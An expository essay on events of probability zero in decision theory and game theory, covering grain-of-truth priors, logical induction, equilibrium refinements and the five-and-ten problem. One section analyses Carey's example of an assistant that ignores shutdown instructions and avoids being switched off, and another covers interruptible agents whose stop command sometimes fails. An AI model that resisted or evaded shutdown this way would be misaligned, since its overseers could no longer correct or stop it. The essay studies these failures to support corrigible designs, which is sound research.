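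It is hard to find a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects an opponent to use one of these strategies does best with another strategy of the same kind, so the set contains its own best responses. But if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response to the larger set lies outside it.

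Determinism causes a further problem in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players choose deterministically and predict each other correctly, the loser of each round could have won by switching. Players who predict correctly and choose their best response must therefore both randomise. But a player who maximises expected value has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that when small random amounts, drawn from a continuous distribution, are added to the payoffs, exact ties have probability zero. The players then choose deterministically and do not learn to predict each other.

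Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. A contrarian program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer false. The oracle avoids this problem by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p. It answers yes to the contrarian half of the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability one half. The programs that can use the oracle form a countable list, so a player can give each a positive prior. The list includes every computable strategy and the best responses to such priors. Deterministic best responses also exist, but they are typically not on the list.

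Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, and say that the 2016 paper did not fully prove it. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing each side about half the time. The solution requires all players to share the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle through successive guesses that eventually become accurate, but it cannot determine when they are accurate enough.

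### Recovering from zero

Probabilities can recover from zero if the learner does not update by multiplying odds. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A learner that meets this requirement, called a logical inductor, can violate Cromwell's rule on any given day. It would still qualify if someone set all its probabilities to zero on day 23, because the requirement applies to the whole infinite sequence of prices.

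A logical inductor does satisfy a weaker condition, non-dogmatism, which says that if a statement cannot be disproved, its price does not approach zero. Suppose a trader buys one share in the statement when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on, and each share pays $1 if the statement is true. The trader never spends more than $1, but if the price approached zero, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares that might still pay out. The definition of a logical inductor rules out such unlimited possible gains from a bounded risk. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) lists a stronger version among the desirable properties of a reasoner: a positive probability for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if there are infinitely many. Logical inductors also have this property, but the guarantee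 concerns the limit and doesn't bound how long a price that is too low takes to recover.

### An assistant that ignores an instruction to stop

A prior that excludes the truth can be dangerous in a machine that is supposed to defer to people. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an assistant starts out uncertain about what a human values and learns it from the human's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and others argued in 2017 that such an assistant has a reason to accept being switched off, because the human's instruction to switch off is evidence that continuing would do harm.

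The argument assumes that the assistant's model can represent the harm. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a task worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is worth 2 or −50, and shutting down is worth 0. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the assistant calculates the value as 2 + 52θ. It then expects 2 or 54, so it goes ahead whatever it has learned about θ and whatever the human says. In 5% of all cases, the error is present and θ is 1. These cases contribute −2.5 to the human's average result, and the other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever instructions the human gives.

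The assistant in this example has the correct prior over θ, but it goes wrong because the true value, −50, is not among the values it considers. Carey adds that a wrong prior could cause the same problem. Suppose the formula is correct but the assistant gives θ = 1 probability zero. It then expects 2 from the task and ignores the instruction to stop. If it instead gave θ = 1 a prior probability of 1%, and humans gave the right instruction 99.5% of the time, one instruction to stop would raise that probability to 67%. The expected value of going on would fall to about −33, and the assistant would shut down. With these numbers, any prior above about one in 5,000 is enough to make it shut down after one instruction.

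Carey doubts that designers can rely on a sufficiently broad prior, because the assistant would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable. Forcing the assistant to obey the shutdown instruction raises the human's average result to 0.9 in the original example. But a faulty assistant will avoid the situation where the human can give that instruction, if it is able to, because it expects to lose by being shut down. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and an assistant that has no incentive to remove or bypass it.

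### Why a positive prior is not enough

A learner that only observes will eventually receive evidence against its false beliefs, but one that acts may not, because its beliefs affect what it gets to see. Suppose the website owner gives a probability of 90% to the hypothesis that showing item B even once would drive away all visitors for good, and 10% to the hypothesis that B is harmless and 90% of visitors would click it. Item A gets 0.3 clicks per visit. Switching to B has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 clicks per visit, so the owner keeps showing A. Data on A alone cannot change the owner's belief about B, so the probability of ruin is still 90% after a million visits. Showing B once would settle the question, but the owner will not do so while that probability is above two thirds.

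Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment a positive prior and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. They take any computable deterministic policy π and an ordinary prior with its average prediction ξ, and define an environment ν that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After any departure from π, the reward is zero forever. They then mix the two:

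$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Every computable environment still has a positive prior, because ξ is part of the mixture. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the relative weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Departing from π yields no reward if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as the value of π is greater than ε, the agent never departs from it. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior.

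Such an agent can perform worse than chance. If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly and the agent earns a point for each correct bit, the agent gets a third of the points, while random guessing would get half. The agent learns the value of its own policy correctly and is wrong only about the actions it avoids. An agent that cares only about the next reward doesn't have this problem, because the prospect of later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

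Leike and Hutter agree that their prior is unnatural, but they know of no accepted definition of a natural one. Even giving the truth positive probability, known as a grain of truth, does not solve the problem when the players don't know the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always plays heads, and the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by adapting to the other, but their dogmatic priors make them both afraid to try.

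The agent can avoid this problem by sometimes acting on a hypothesis other than the one it finds most convincing. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as would be best in that environment for a while, and then draws again. The website owner would have a 10% chance of drawing the harmless world each time, so would soon show B. Leike and colleagues prove that players who all use Thompson sampling over the oracle's list of environments converge to an approximate equilibrium even in an unknown game.

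But if B really does drive everyone away, the same method ruins the site. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that this danger is general. An agent guaranteed to approach the best possible performance from wherever it finds itself, in any computable environment, must keep trying everything. Eventually every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes impossible to bring about. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) explores more when it expects to learn more, but such selective exploration does not remove this risk.

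### Exploring while operators interrupt

Interrupting a learning agent to keep it safe may also prevent it from exploring. In Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats the interruptions as part of the task, going outside is worth at most 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to remain interruptible but learn as if interruptions would never happen again.

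They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy. The robot must still try every action in every situation infinitely often, which it can't do if the operator's command always takes effect in certain situations. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the command take effect with a probability θ that stays below one and approaches one over time. For example, on the nth visit to a situation the robot can explore with probability $1/\sqrt n$ and obey with probability $\theta = 1 - 1/\sqrt n$. With two actions, each then has a probability of at least

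$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt n} = \frac{1}{2n}.$$

These probabilities shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, which guarantees infinitely many tries. The sum grows slowly, reaching only about seven over the first million visits.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under these conditions, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, converges to the policy that would be best without interruptions. It does so because it values each action by the best action that could follow. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows, which the operator may have imposed, so it must be modified to converge to the same policy.

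The exploration makes the robot less safe. The stop command has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on the hundredth visit to a situation, and a 1 in 100 chance on the ten-thousandth. The proof also assumes that the robot can get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

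## What should a player believe after a move that had probability zero?

When a player makes a move that had probability zero, Bayes' theorem gives the other players 0/0 instead of a belief about what led to it. Game theorists can't ignore such moves, because what would happen after them is often the reason nobody makes them. They usually assume that players make every move by mistake with some small probability, then shrink that probability towards zero. The resulting belief depends on which mistakes the theorist assumes are more common.

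### Threats that nobody tests

A strategy is a player's policy for a whole game. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others, meaning that it maximises the player's expected payoff. Expected payoff weights each situation by its probability, so what a strategy prescribes in a situation that never arises has no effect on the expected payoff of the player who adopts it. The prescription may still change what other players do.

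*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly, but sometimes breaks things when it moves quickly. Robot two sees robot one's speed and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling lets it repair breakages but may obstruct robot one. The table gives their expected payoffs, with robot one's first.

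| | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols whatever it sees. If robot one slowed down, it would get only 1, but robot two would get 5 by patrolling instead of 6, so its threat to patrol is empty. Reinhard Selten ruled out such threats in 1965 with subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that players could treat as a game of its own. Robot two must then patrol only if robot one moves quickly. Robot one now gets 2 at either speed, so either speed is consistent with subgame perfection.

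### One game with two answers

Robot two sees robot one's move, so it needs no belief about that move. In the next game, player 1 chooses Out, L or R. Player 2 learns only whether player 1 chose Out, and picks a or b if player 1 did not.

| | Player 2 picks a | Player 2 picks b |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

L with a is a Nash equilibrium. So is Out with b, since player 1 would get 0 from L or R and player 2 never has to choose. Subgame perfection does not remove the second equilibrium, because the choice between a and b is not a game of its own. The payoffs from that choice depend on whether player 1 chose L or R, which player 2 doesn't know.

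If player 2 believes that L has probability m, then a is worth m and b is worth 1 − m, so a is better when m is above one half. Bayes' theorem gives

$$m = P(L \mid \text{not Out}) = \frac{P(L)}{P(L) + P(R)}.$$

This is 1 in the first equilibrium and 0/0 in the second.

Suppose that player 1 intends to choose Out but trembles, choosing L by mistake with probability ε and R with probability ε². Then m = ε/(ε + ε²) = 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 1%, player 2 is 99% sure of L, and m approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Player 2 picks a, so player 1 does better to choose L, and Out is no longer an equilibrium. If the two tremble probabilities are swapped, m approaches 0 instead. Player 2 then picks b, and player 1 is right to choose Out.

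| Tremble on L | Tremble on R | Limit of m | Player 2's best reply | Does Out survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε² | 1 | a | No |
| 3ε | ε | 3/4 | a | No |
| ε | ε | 1/2 | a or b | Yes, if player 2 picks a at most two thirds of the time |
| ε² | ε | 0 | b | Yes |

L with a survives all of these trembles, because player 1 then chooses L on purpose far more often than R by mistake.

When a website shows an item at random on 1% of visits, the draws actually happen, and the records show how often each item appeared. Trembles are imaginary and their probabilities shrink to zero, so we could not learn the ratio of those probabilities from any record of play in which everyone chooses Out.

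### Which mistakes are more likely?

Selten's trembling-hand perfection, from 1975, uses Nash equilibria in which players must give every action, at every point in the game, at least some minimum probability above zero. A set of strategies is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of such equilibria for at least one way of shrinking all the minimums to zero. Because one way is enough, Out with b and L with a are both trembling-hand perfect, so the definition does not distinguish between the rows of the table.

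Later proposals restrict the trembles. In 1978 Roger Myerson suggested that players make worse mistakes much less often than milder ones. R always gives player 1 nothing, so L is better than R if there is any chance that player 2 picks a. R is then the worse mistake, so player 2 should believe that player 1 chose L, and should therefore pick a. This eliminates the equilibrium in which player 1 picks Out and player 2 picks b. Another argument, called forward induction, treats the surprising move as deliberate. Player 1 would not give up a certain 2 for R, but might give it up for L in the hope of 3.

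Both arguments favour a, and they are convincing if player 1 is roughly sensible even when making an unexpected move. If player 1 enters moves on a keyboard where R is next to Out, b may be the better reply. Player 2 can't tell from the payoffs alone which explanation is right.

### Making the belief part of the equilibrium

David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium, from 1982, lists the players' beliefs alongside their strategies. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, such as "after L" and "after R" for player 2. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies σ and beliefs μ, where μ gives a probability to each position in every information set. They must meet two conditions:

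- At every information set, including those that σ never reaches, the player's strategy is optimal given μ and the other players' strategies.
- Some sequence of strategies with full support converges to σ, and the beliefs that Bayes' theorem derives from those strategies converge to μ.

If player 1 chooses Out, every value of m meets the second condition. Trembles of mε on L and (1 − m)ε on R produce any value strictly between 0 and 1, and trembles of ε on one move and ε² on the other produce 0 or 1. Out with b is therefore a sequential equilibrium for any m up to one half. The second condition restricts beliefs more in games with several uninformed players. If a third player also learned only that player 1 had not chosen Out, players 2 and 3 would have to hold the same belief about L, because both beliefs come from the same trembles.

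Kreps and Wilson use trembles only to derive beliefs, whereas Selten also requires each strategy to be a best response to opponents who tremble slightly. Suppose robot two's strategy is to patrol only after a quick move, but it fails to patrol then with probability ε and patrols after a slow move with probability δ. Robot one gets 2 + 2ε from moving quickly and 2 − δ from moving slowly. Moving slowly is part of a sequential equilibrium because the payoffs tie when ε and δ are zero, but it is not part of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium because moving quickly is better whenever they are positive. The two concepts differ only in special cases, such as this tie.

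### Beliefs without trembles

A theorist can also define beliefs about unplayed moves directly. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2018) compares three ways of doing so.

The oldest takes conditional probability as the basic notion, as Hájek recommends. Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti worked it out in the 1930s, Alfréd Rényi supplied the main axioms in 1955, and Myerson applied it to games in 1986. The player has an ordinary probability distribution for each event that could serve as a condition, and a chain rule connects them:

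$$P(V \mid U) = P(V \mid X)\,P(X \mid U) \quad \text{if } V \text{ is part of } X \text{ and } X \text{ is part of } U.$$

Let V be the choice of L, X the choice of L or R, and U any choice at all. If player 1 is certain to choose Out, the rule becomes 0 = m × 0, which is true for every m. The rule does constrain beliefs about several unplayed moves. Suppose there is a third unplayed move, S, and player 2 would give L a probability of 50% on learning that the move was L or R, and "L or R" a probability of 80% on learning only that it was not Out. Then player 2 must give L a probability of 50% × 80% = 40% in the second case.

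The rule applies only when one condition contains another, so beliefs may contradict each other when neither condition contains the other. Halpern gives an example with four outcomes and beliefs conditional on pairs of them. Outcome 3 is twice as probable as outcome 1, outcome 1 is as probable as outcome 2, outcome 2 is twice as probable as outcome 4, and outcome 4 is as probable as outcome 3. Together, these beliefs imply that outcome 3 is four times as probable as itself. One player's beliefs cannot conflict in this way if the player never forgets anything, because each information set then either lies inside an earlier one or does not overlap it.

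In 1991, Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proposed lexicographic beliefs, in which a player has a ranked list of distributions μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on. After an event, the player removes every distribution that gave the event probability zero and conditions the others on it. For example, player 2's first distribution might give probability one to player 1 choosing Out, the second to L and the third to R. If player 1 does not choose Out, player 2 removes the first distribution and is then certain of L. If the second and third distributions were swapped, player 2 would be certain of R.

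The player also uses the list to make decisions in advance, comparing options by their expected payoff under μ₀ and using the later distributions only to break ties. Before the game starts, a and b both give player 2 an expected payoff of 2 under μ₀, and μ₁ breaks the tie in favour of a.

The third approach uses infinitesimals, as some defenders of regularity do. If L has infinitesimal probability ε and R has probability ε², then m is ε/(ε + ε²) = 1/(1 + ε), and the closest real number is 1. A single distribution thus replaces a sequence of shrinking trembles.

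Halpern shows that when the number of possibilities is finite, lexicographic and infinitesimal beliefs can represent the same preferences among bets with ordinary payoffs. In the same finite setting, primitive conditional probabilities correspond one to one to lexicographic lists in which no two distributions give positive probability to the same outcome. Lists without this restriction can represent preferences that no system of conditional probabilities can. For example, suppose μ₀ gives each of two outcomes a probability of one half, and μ₁ gives the first outcome probability one. The player then prefers a £1 bet on the first outcome to a £1 bet on the second, but prefers a £1.01 bet on the second to either of those.

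When there are infinitely many possibilities, infinitesimal probabilities can represent beliefs that no list can. Halpern argues that this matters even for finite games, because theorists often model all the beliefs players could have about one another's beliefs, and there are infinitely many of these.

In the game with Out, none of these approaches gives player 2 a reason to choose a over b. Each produces a well-defined belief, but the theorist still has to choose the value of m, the order of the list or the sizes of the infinitesimals.

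### Unplayed moves in causal games

A multi-agent influence diagram is a graph of a game, with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows into a decision come from the nodes whose values the player knows when making it, and those values form the decision's context. A policy is fully stochastic if it has full support in every context. A Nash equilibrium can include very bad decisions in contexts with probability zero, so *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) adapts Selten's two refinements to these diagrams.

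The 2021 paper derives players' beliefs from the probabilities that their policies produce, so a player has no belief after a move that had probability zero. Fully stochastic policies avoid this problem by giving every action positive probability. They appear in the definition of trembling-hand perfection, which requires a minimum probability for every action in every context, and in the paper's algorithm for finding subgame-perfect equilibria. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary fully stochastic policy for each player, then improves the decisions, working backwards from those that depend on no others. The equilibria themselves may still be deterministic.

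A causal game is a diagram of this kind whose arrows represent causes, so an analyst can also use it to predict the results of interventions. The 2023 paper by Hammond and colleagues uses a causal game to model a job market. Half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and going to university costs 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm sees only whether a worker has a degree. It gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one, so it does better by hiring when the probability that the worker is hard-working is above one third. The game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium.

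| Who goes to university | Chance that the firm hires a graduate | Chance that it hires a non-graduate | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Anything from 0 to 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Half of hard-working workers | 100% | 80% | 4 |
| Everybody | 100% | Anything from 0 to 60% | 3.5 |

When everybody goes to university, workers go because the firm would often reject a non-graduate, although it never meets one. Rejecting a non-graduate makes sense only if the firm thinks the probability that they are hard-working is at most one third. If non-graduates could only arise by mistake, lazy workers would have to skip university at least twice as often as hard-working ones to justify that belief. If both made the mistake equally often, the firm would hire non-graduates, and nobody would have a reason to go to university.

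If the firm's payoff depended on the degree and not on temperament, the firm would not need a belief about temperament. In a game tree, its decision would still not be a separate subgame, because the firm could not see the worker's temperament. But the diagram shows that temperament is irrelevant to the decision, so subgame perfection applies and determines the firm's reply even to a degree that nobody was expected to have.

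Suppose an analyst asks how well off workers are, given that they went to university. Hammond and colleagues answer such questions by dropping every equilibrium that gives the observation probability zero. This removes the first equilibrium and leaves payoffs of 4 and 3.5.

An intervention can force a move that had probability zero, so the analyst cannot drop the first equilibrium in the same way. If someone makes a worker go to university without the firm knowing, and the firm hires graduates with probability q, the worker's expected payoff is 5q − 1.5. In the first equilibrium q can have any value, so the payoff can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5, although the paper lists only the two ends of this range. Trembling-hand perfection does not narrow the range, because the firm hires graduates if both kinds of worker go to university by mistake equally often, but rejects them if lazy workers do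 so more than twice as often as hard-working ones.

The answer also depends on who knows about the intervention. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the method to interventions that only some players know about. If a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows this, graduates and non-graduates both have positive probability, and a degree is no evidence of temperament. The firm believes that any applicant is hard-working with probability one half, so it hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. The lottery is a fully stochastic policy that someone actually carries out, so Bayes' theorem determines the firm's belief without any assumption about mistakes.

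## How can an agent evaluate an action it is certain not to take?

To choose well, an agent has to compare what it would get from each option, including the ones it will reject. If it is already certain which option it will take, the others have probability zero, and the usual formula for their value gives 0/0, which is undefined. The agent can therefore believe almost anything about them, and some of these beliefs lead it to reject the best option. Decision theorists have tried giving every option a small probability and replacing conditional probability with something else, but no repair is known to work in every case.

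### Evidential and causal decision theory

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes evidential decision theory as the view that an option's merit depends on its evidential connections to possible outcomes. In causal decision theory, it depends on the agent's beliefs about the option's causal connections to them. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the difference into formulas. A hidden state s may influence both the agent's action a and the outcome e, which has utility u(e). The two theories value the action as

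$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{EDT}}(a) &= \sum_e u(e) \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a), \\
V_{\text{CDT}}(a) &= \sum_e u(e) \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

An evidential agent treats its own action as evidence about the state, while a causal agent treats the action as an intervention, in the sense of Pearl's do-operator. Considering an action therefore does not change a causal agent's beliefs about the state.

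Evidential and causal decision theory disagree in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking the opaque box alone and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only the opaque box. A causal agent reasons that the contents are already fixed and that the transparent box adds $1,000 either way, so it takes both. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

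The evidential formula is a version of Jeffrey's, so it is undefined for an action with probability zero. The causal formula omits P(s | a) but still contains P(e | s, a). If the action has probability zero, the agent cannot calculate P(e | s, a) from its probabilities for states, actions and outcomes, so it needs a causal model that specifies what the action would do in each state.

### An agent that is sure to choose well

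This problem affects every perfectly rational evidential agent, as Pruss (2026) points out in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*. Suppose A has a higher expected utility than B. A perfectly rational agent then has no chance of choosing B, so P(B) = 0 and B's expected utility is undefined, even though the agent was supposed to reject B because of it.

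Real people make mistakes, so perhaps they always have some chance of choosing B. Pruss is not entirely satisfied with this. Someone choosing between a donut and a year of torture may have no chance of choosing the torture, and we would still like to call choosing the donut rational.

The answer also poses a problem for the statistician I. J. Good's theorem on the value of information. On its usual interpretation, a perfectly rational agent can expect to do at least as well with more information as with less, under some independence conditions. Suppose the website owner knows that 30% of visitors click item A, and thinks that B's click rate is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Without more information, the owner shows B and expects 0.5 clicks per visit. An owner who first learns B's rate can show the better item, and expects 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. But an owner who misreads B's rate and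 always shows the worse item gets only 0.2 on average.

The theorem therefore does not hold for imperfect agents, and Pruss argues that we need the idea of a perfectly rational agent to interpret it. Such an agent is certain to maximise expected utility, so the value of each option it rejects is undefined. Pruss thinks we could probably restate the theorem for agents whose mistakes become ever rarer, but would prefer not to have to.

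### The five-and-ten problem

An undefined value can also lead to a bad choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose the agent knows its own program and is certain that it will take the $5. The probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is then 0/0, so the agent can believe, without contradicting its probabilities, that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. An agent with this belief takes the $5, which makes its prediction about itself correct.

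Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* notes that the agent could just as consistently be certain that it will take the $10 and believe that taking the $5 would be bad. Evidential decision theory allows both this state and the bad one, in which the agent is certain to take the $5, but a tiny probability of taking the $10 can be enough to remove the bad one. Suppose the agent gives "I take the $10 and get $10" a probability of one in a million, and gives "I take the $10" the same probability. The probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 is then exactly 1, so the agent values the $10 correctly and takes it.

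### A valid proof that leads to the wrong choice

Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that uses logic instead of probabilities. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it knows its own program and knows that it gets whichever bill it takes.

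The reason is Löb's theorem. If a sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find a proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
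3. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's theory can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent's mistake is to use a logical "if" statement, which is true whenever its condition is false, as a guide to what would happen if the condition were met.

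Changing the search procedure helps only partly. Suppose the agent searches for proofs about its payoffs, shortest first, and takes the better option. In this simple world it takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they do not get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the agent may find one first.

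### When the probability is positive but the value is wrong

An agent might avoid certainty about its own actions by allowing for hardware faults. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows why this isn't enough, using the example of an agent that is almost certain to take a suboptimal action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it.

Suppose the agent normally takes the $5 bill, has a one-in-a-million chance of damage that would make it take the $10, and would have to pay $8 to reset itself if damaged. Taking the $10 would mean it was damaged, so an evidential agent values the $10 bill at 10 − 8 = $2 and prefers the $5. Every probability in this calculation is positive and correct. But although this agent would currently take the $10 only because of damage, an agent that took it because it was worth more would not need a reset. The causal formula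 keeps the chance of damage at one in a million for both bills, which gives the $10 bill a value of almost exactly $10.

Demski and Garrabrant add that uncertainty about the situation may not help either. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still go wrong when it reasons about the case in which it does.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's actual policy is deterministic, but they require the agent's model of itself to give every action a positive probability. They accept this mismatch. The requirement makes the value of every action well defined, but the values still depend on what the model treats as the likely cause of an unusual action.

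### Imagining that the action is forced

Causal decision theory gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. It supposes that something outside the agent's program sets the action, so the program's actual output doesn't matter. But as Taylor points out, if an agent in a deterministic world is going to take the $10, it could take the $5 only if a physical law failed. That failure might have important consequences besides changing which bill the agent takes.

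A causal model usually avoids this difficulty by representing the action as a single node that can be set freely. Soares and Fallenstein object that a sufficiently detailed model would contain transistors instead of that node. In their example, an agent might overheat, and some of its actions take more computation than others. A model that leaves out the transistors may miss the risk that an action overheats the agent.

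A causal agent can also give weight to impossible combinations of actions. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent that expects its copy to cooperate with probability p expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. But the copies always act alike, so the cases in which they differ have probability zero. An evidential agent expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. Many decision theorists still consider defection rational, since neither agent's choice causes the other's. The evidential agent must also be unsure of its own choice, because the expected payoff of an action it is certain not to take is undefined.

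### Learning from random actions

An agent that faces the same choice many times can explore, and so learn from experience what the $10 bill is worth. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. If it knows that the current choice is not exploratory, it again assigns probability zero to the other actions. The agent may also treat exploratory rounds as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. One way to keep exploration unpredictable is to make the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

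Exploration measures what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read its program and wants to hire someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it.

Suppose the job pays $100 a night, a theft is worth $50, and the interviewer tolerates an agent that steals only when it explores. The agent has recorded earnings of $150 on nights with a theft and $100 on nights without one, so it concludes that it should steal every night. But the interviewer would not hire an agent with that policy, so the agent would earn nothing. The records are accurate, but more of them would not correct the agent's conclusion, because they contain only thefts that the interviewer could not predict.

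### Taking a limit of uncertain agents

Taylor's post keeps evidential decision theory but chooses among the agent's possible beliefs about zero-probability actions. It builds on the reflective oracles that Leike and colleagues used for players who predict one another. A conditional oracle compares two conditional probabilities. For example, it can say whether a program is more likely to win if it takes action 1 or action 2. The comparison avoids division by multiplying both sides by the denominators:

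$$P(\text{win and } a_1)\,P(a_2) > P(\text{win and } a_2)\,P(a_1).$$

If action 2 has probability zero, both sides of the comparison are zero, so neither action ranks higher. An ordinary version of the oracle could then give any answer, including one that keeps the agent choosing the $5.

Taylor therefore considers probability distributions over oracles. A fully mixed distribution gives every possible oracle a positive probability, so the agent takes each action with positive probability and every comparison has a definite answer. Roughly, an acceptable distribution's answers must be limits of the correct answers for a sequence of fully mixed distributions that converges to it. This resembles trembling-hand perfection, but it applies to a single agent's beliefs about itself.

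Taylor proves that an acceptable distribution always exists, and that with any such distribution an evidential agent takes the $10 with probability one. The second result holds because, under a fully mixed distribution, the agent takes each bill with positive probability and the $10 is always better. The oracle must therefore favour the $10 at every stage and in the limit.

To handle more than two actions, the post divides the decision among several small agents. The first either takes an action or passes control to the second, which chooses among the rest. Taylor originally wrote that this would not cause problems, but later found a counterexample. In it, the first agent can stop, for a payoff of 0, or pass to the second agent, which can choose a payoff of 1/2 or 1.

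| First agent | Second agent's choice if it gets control | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1/2 | Nearly 99% | 1/2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| Pass | 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Stop | 1/2 | 0.0001% | 0 |

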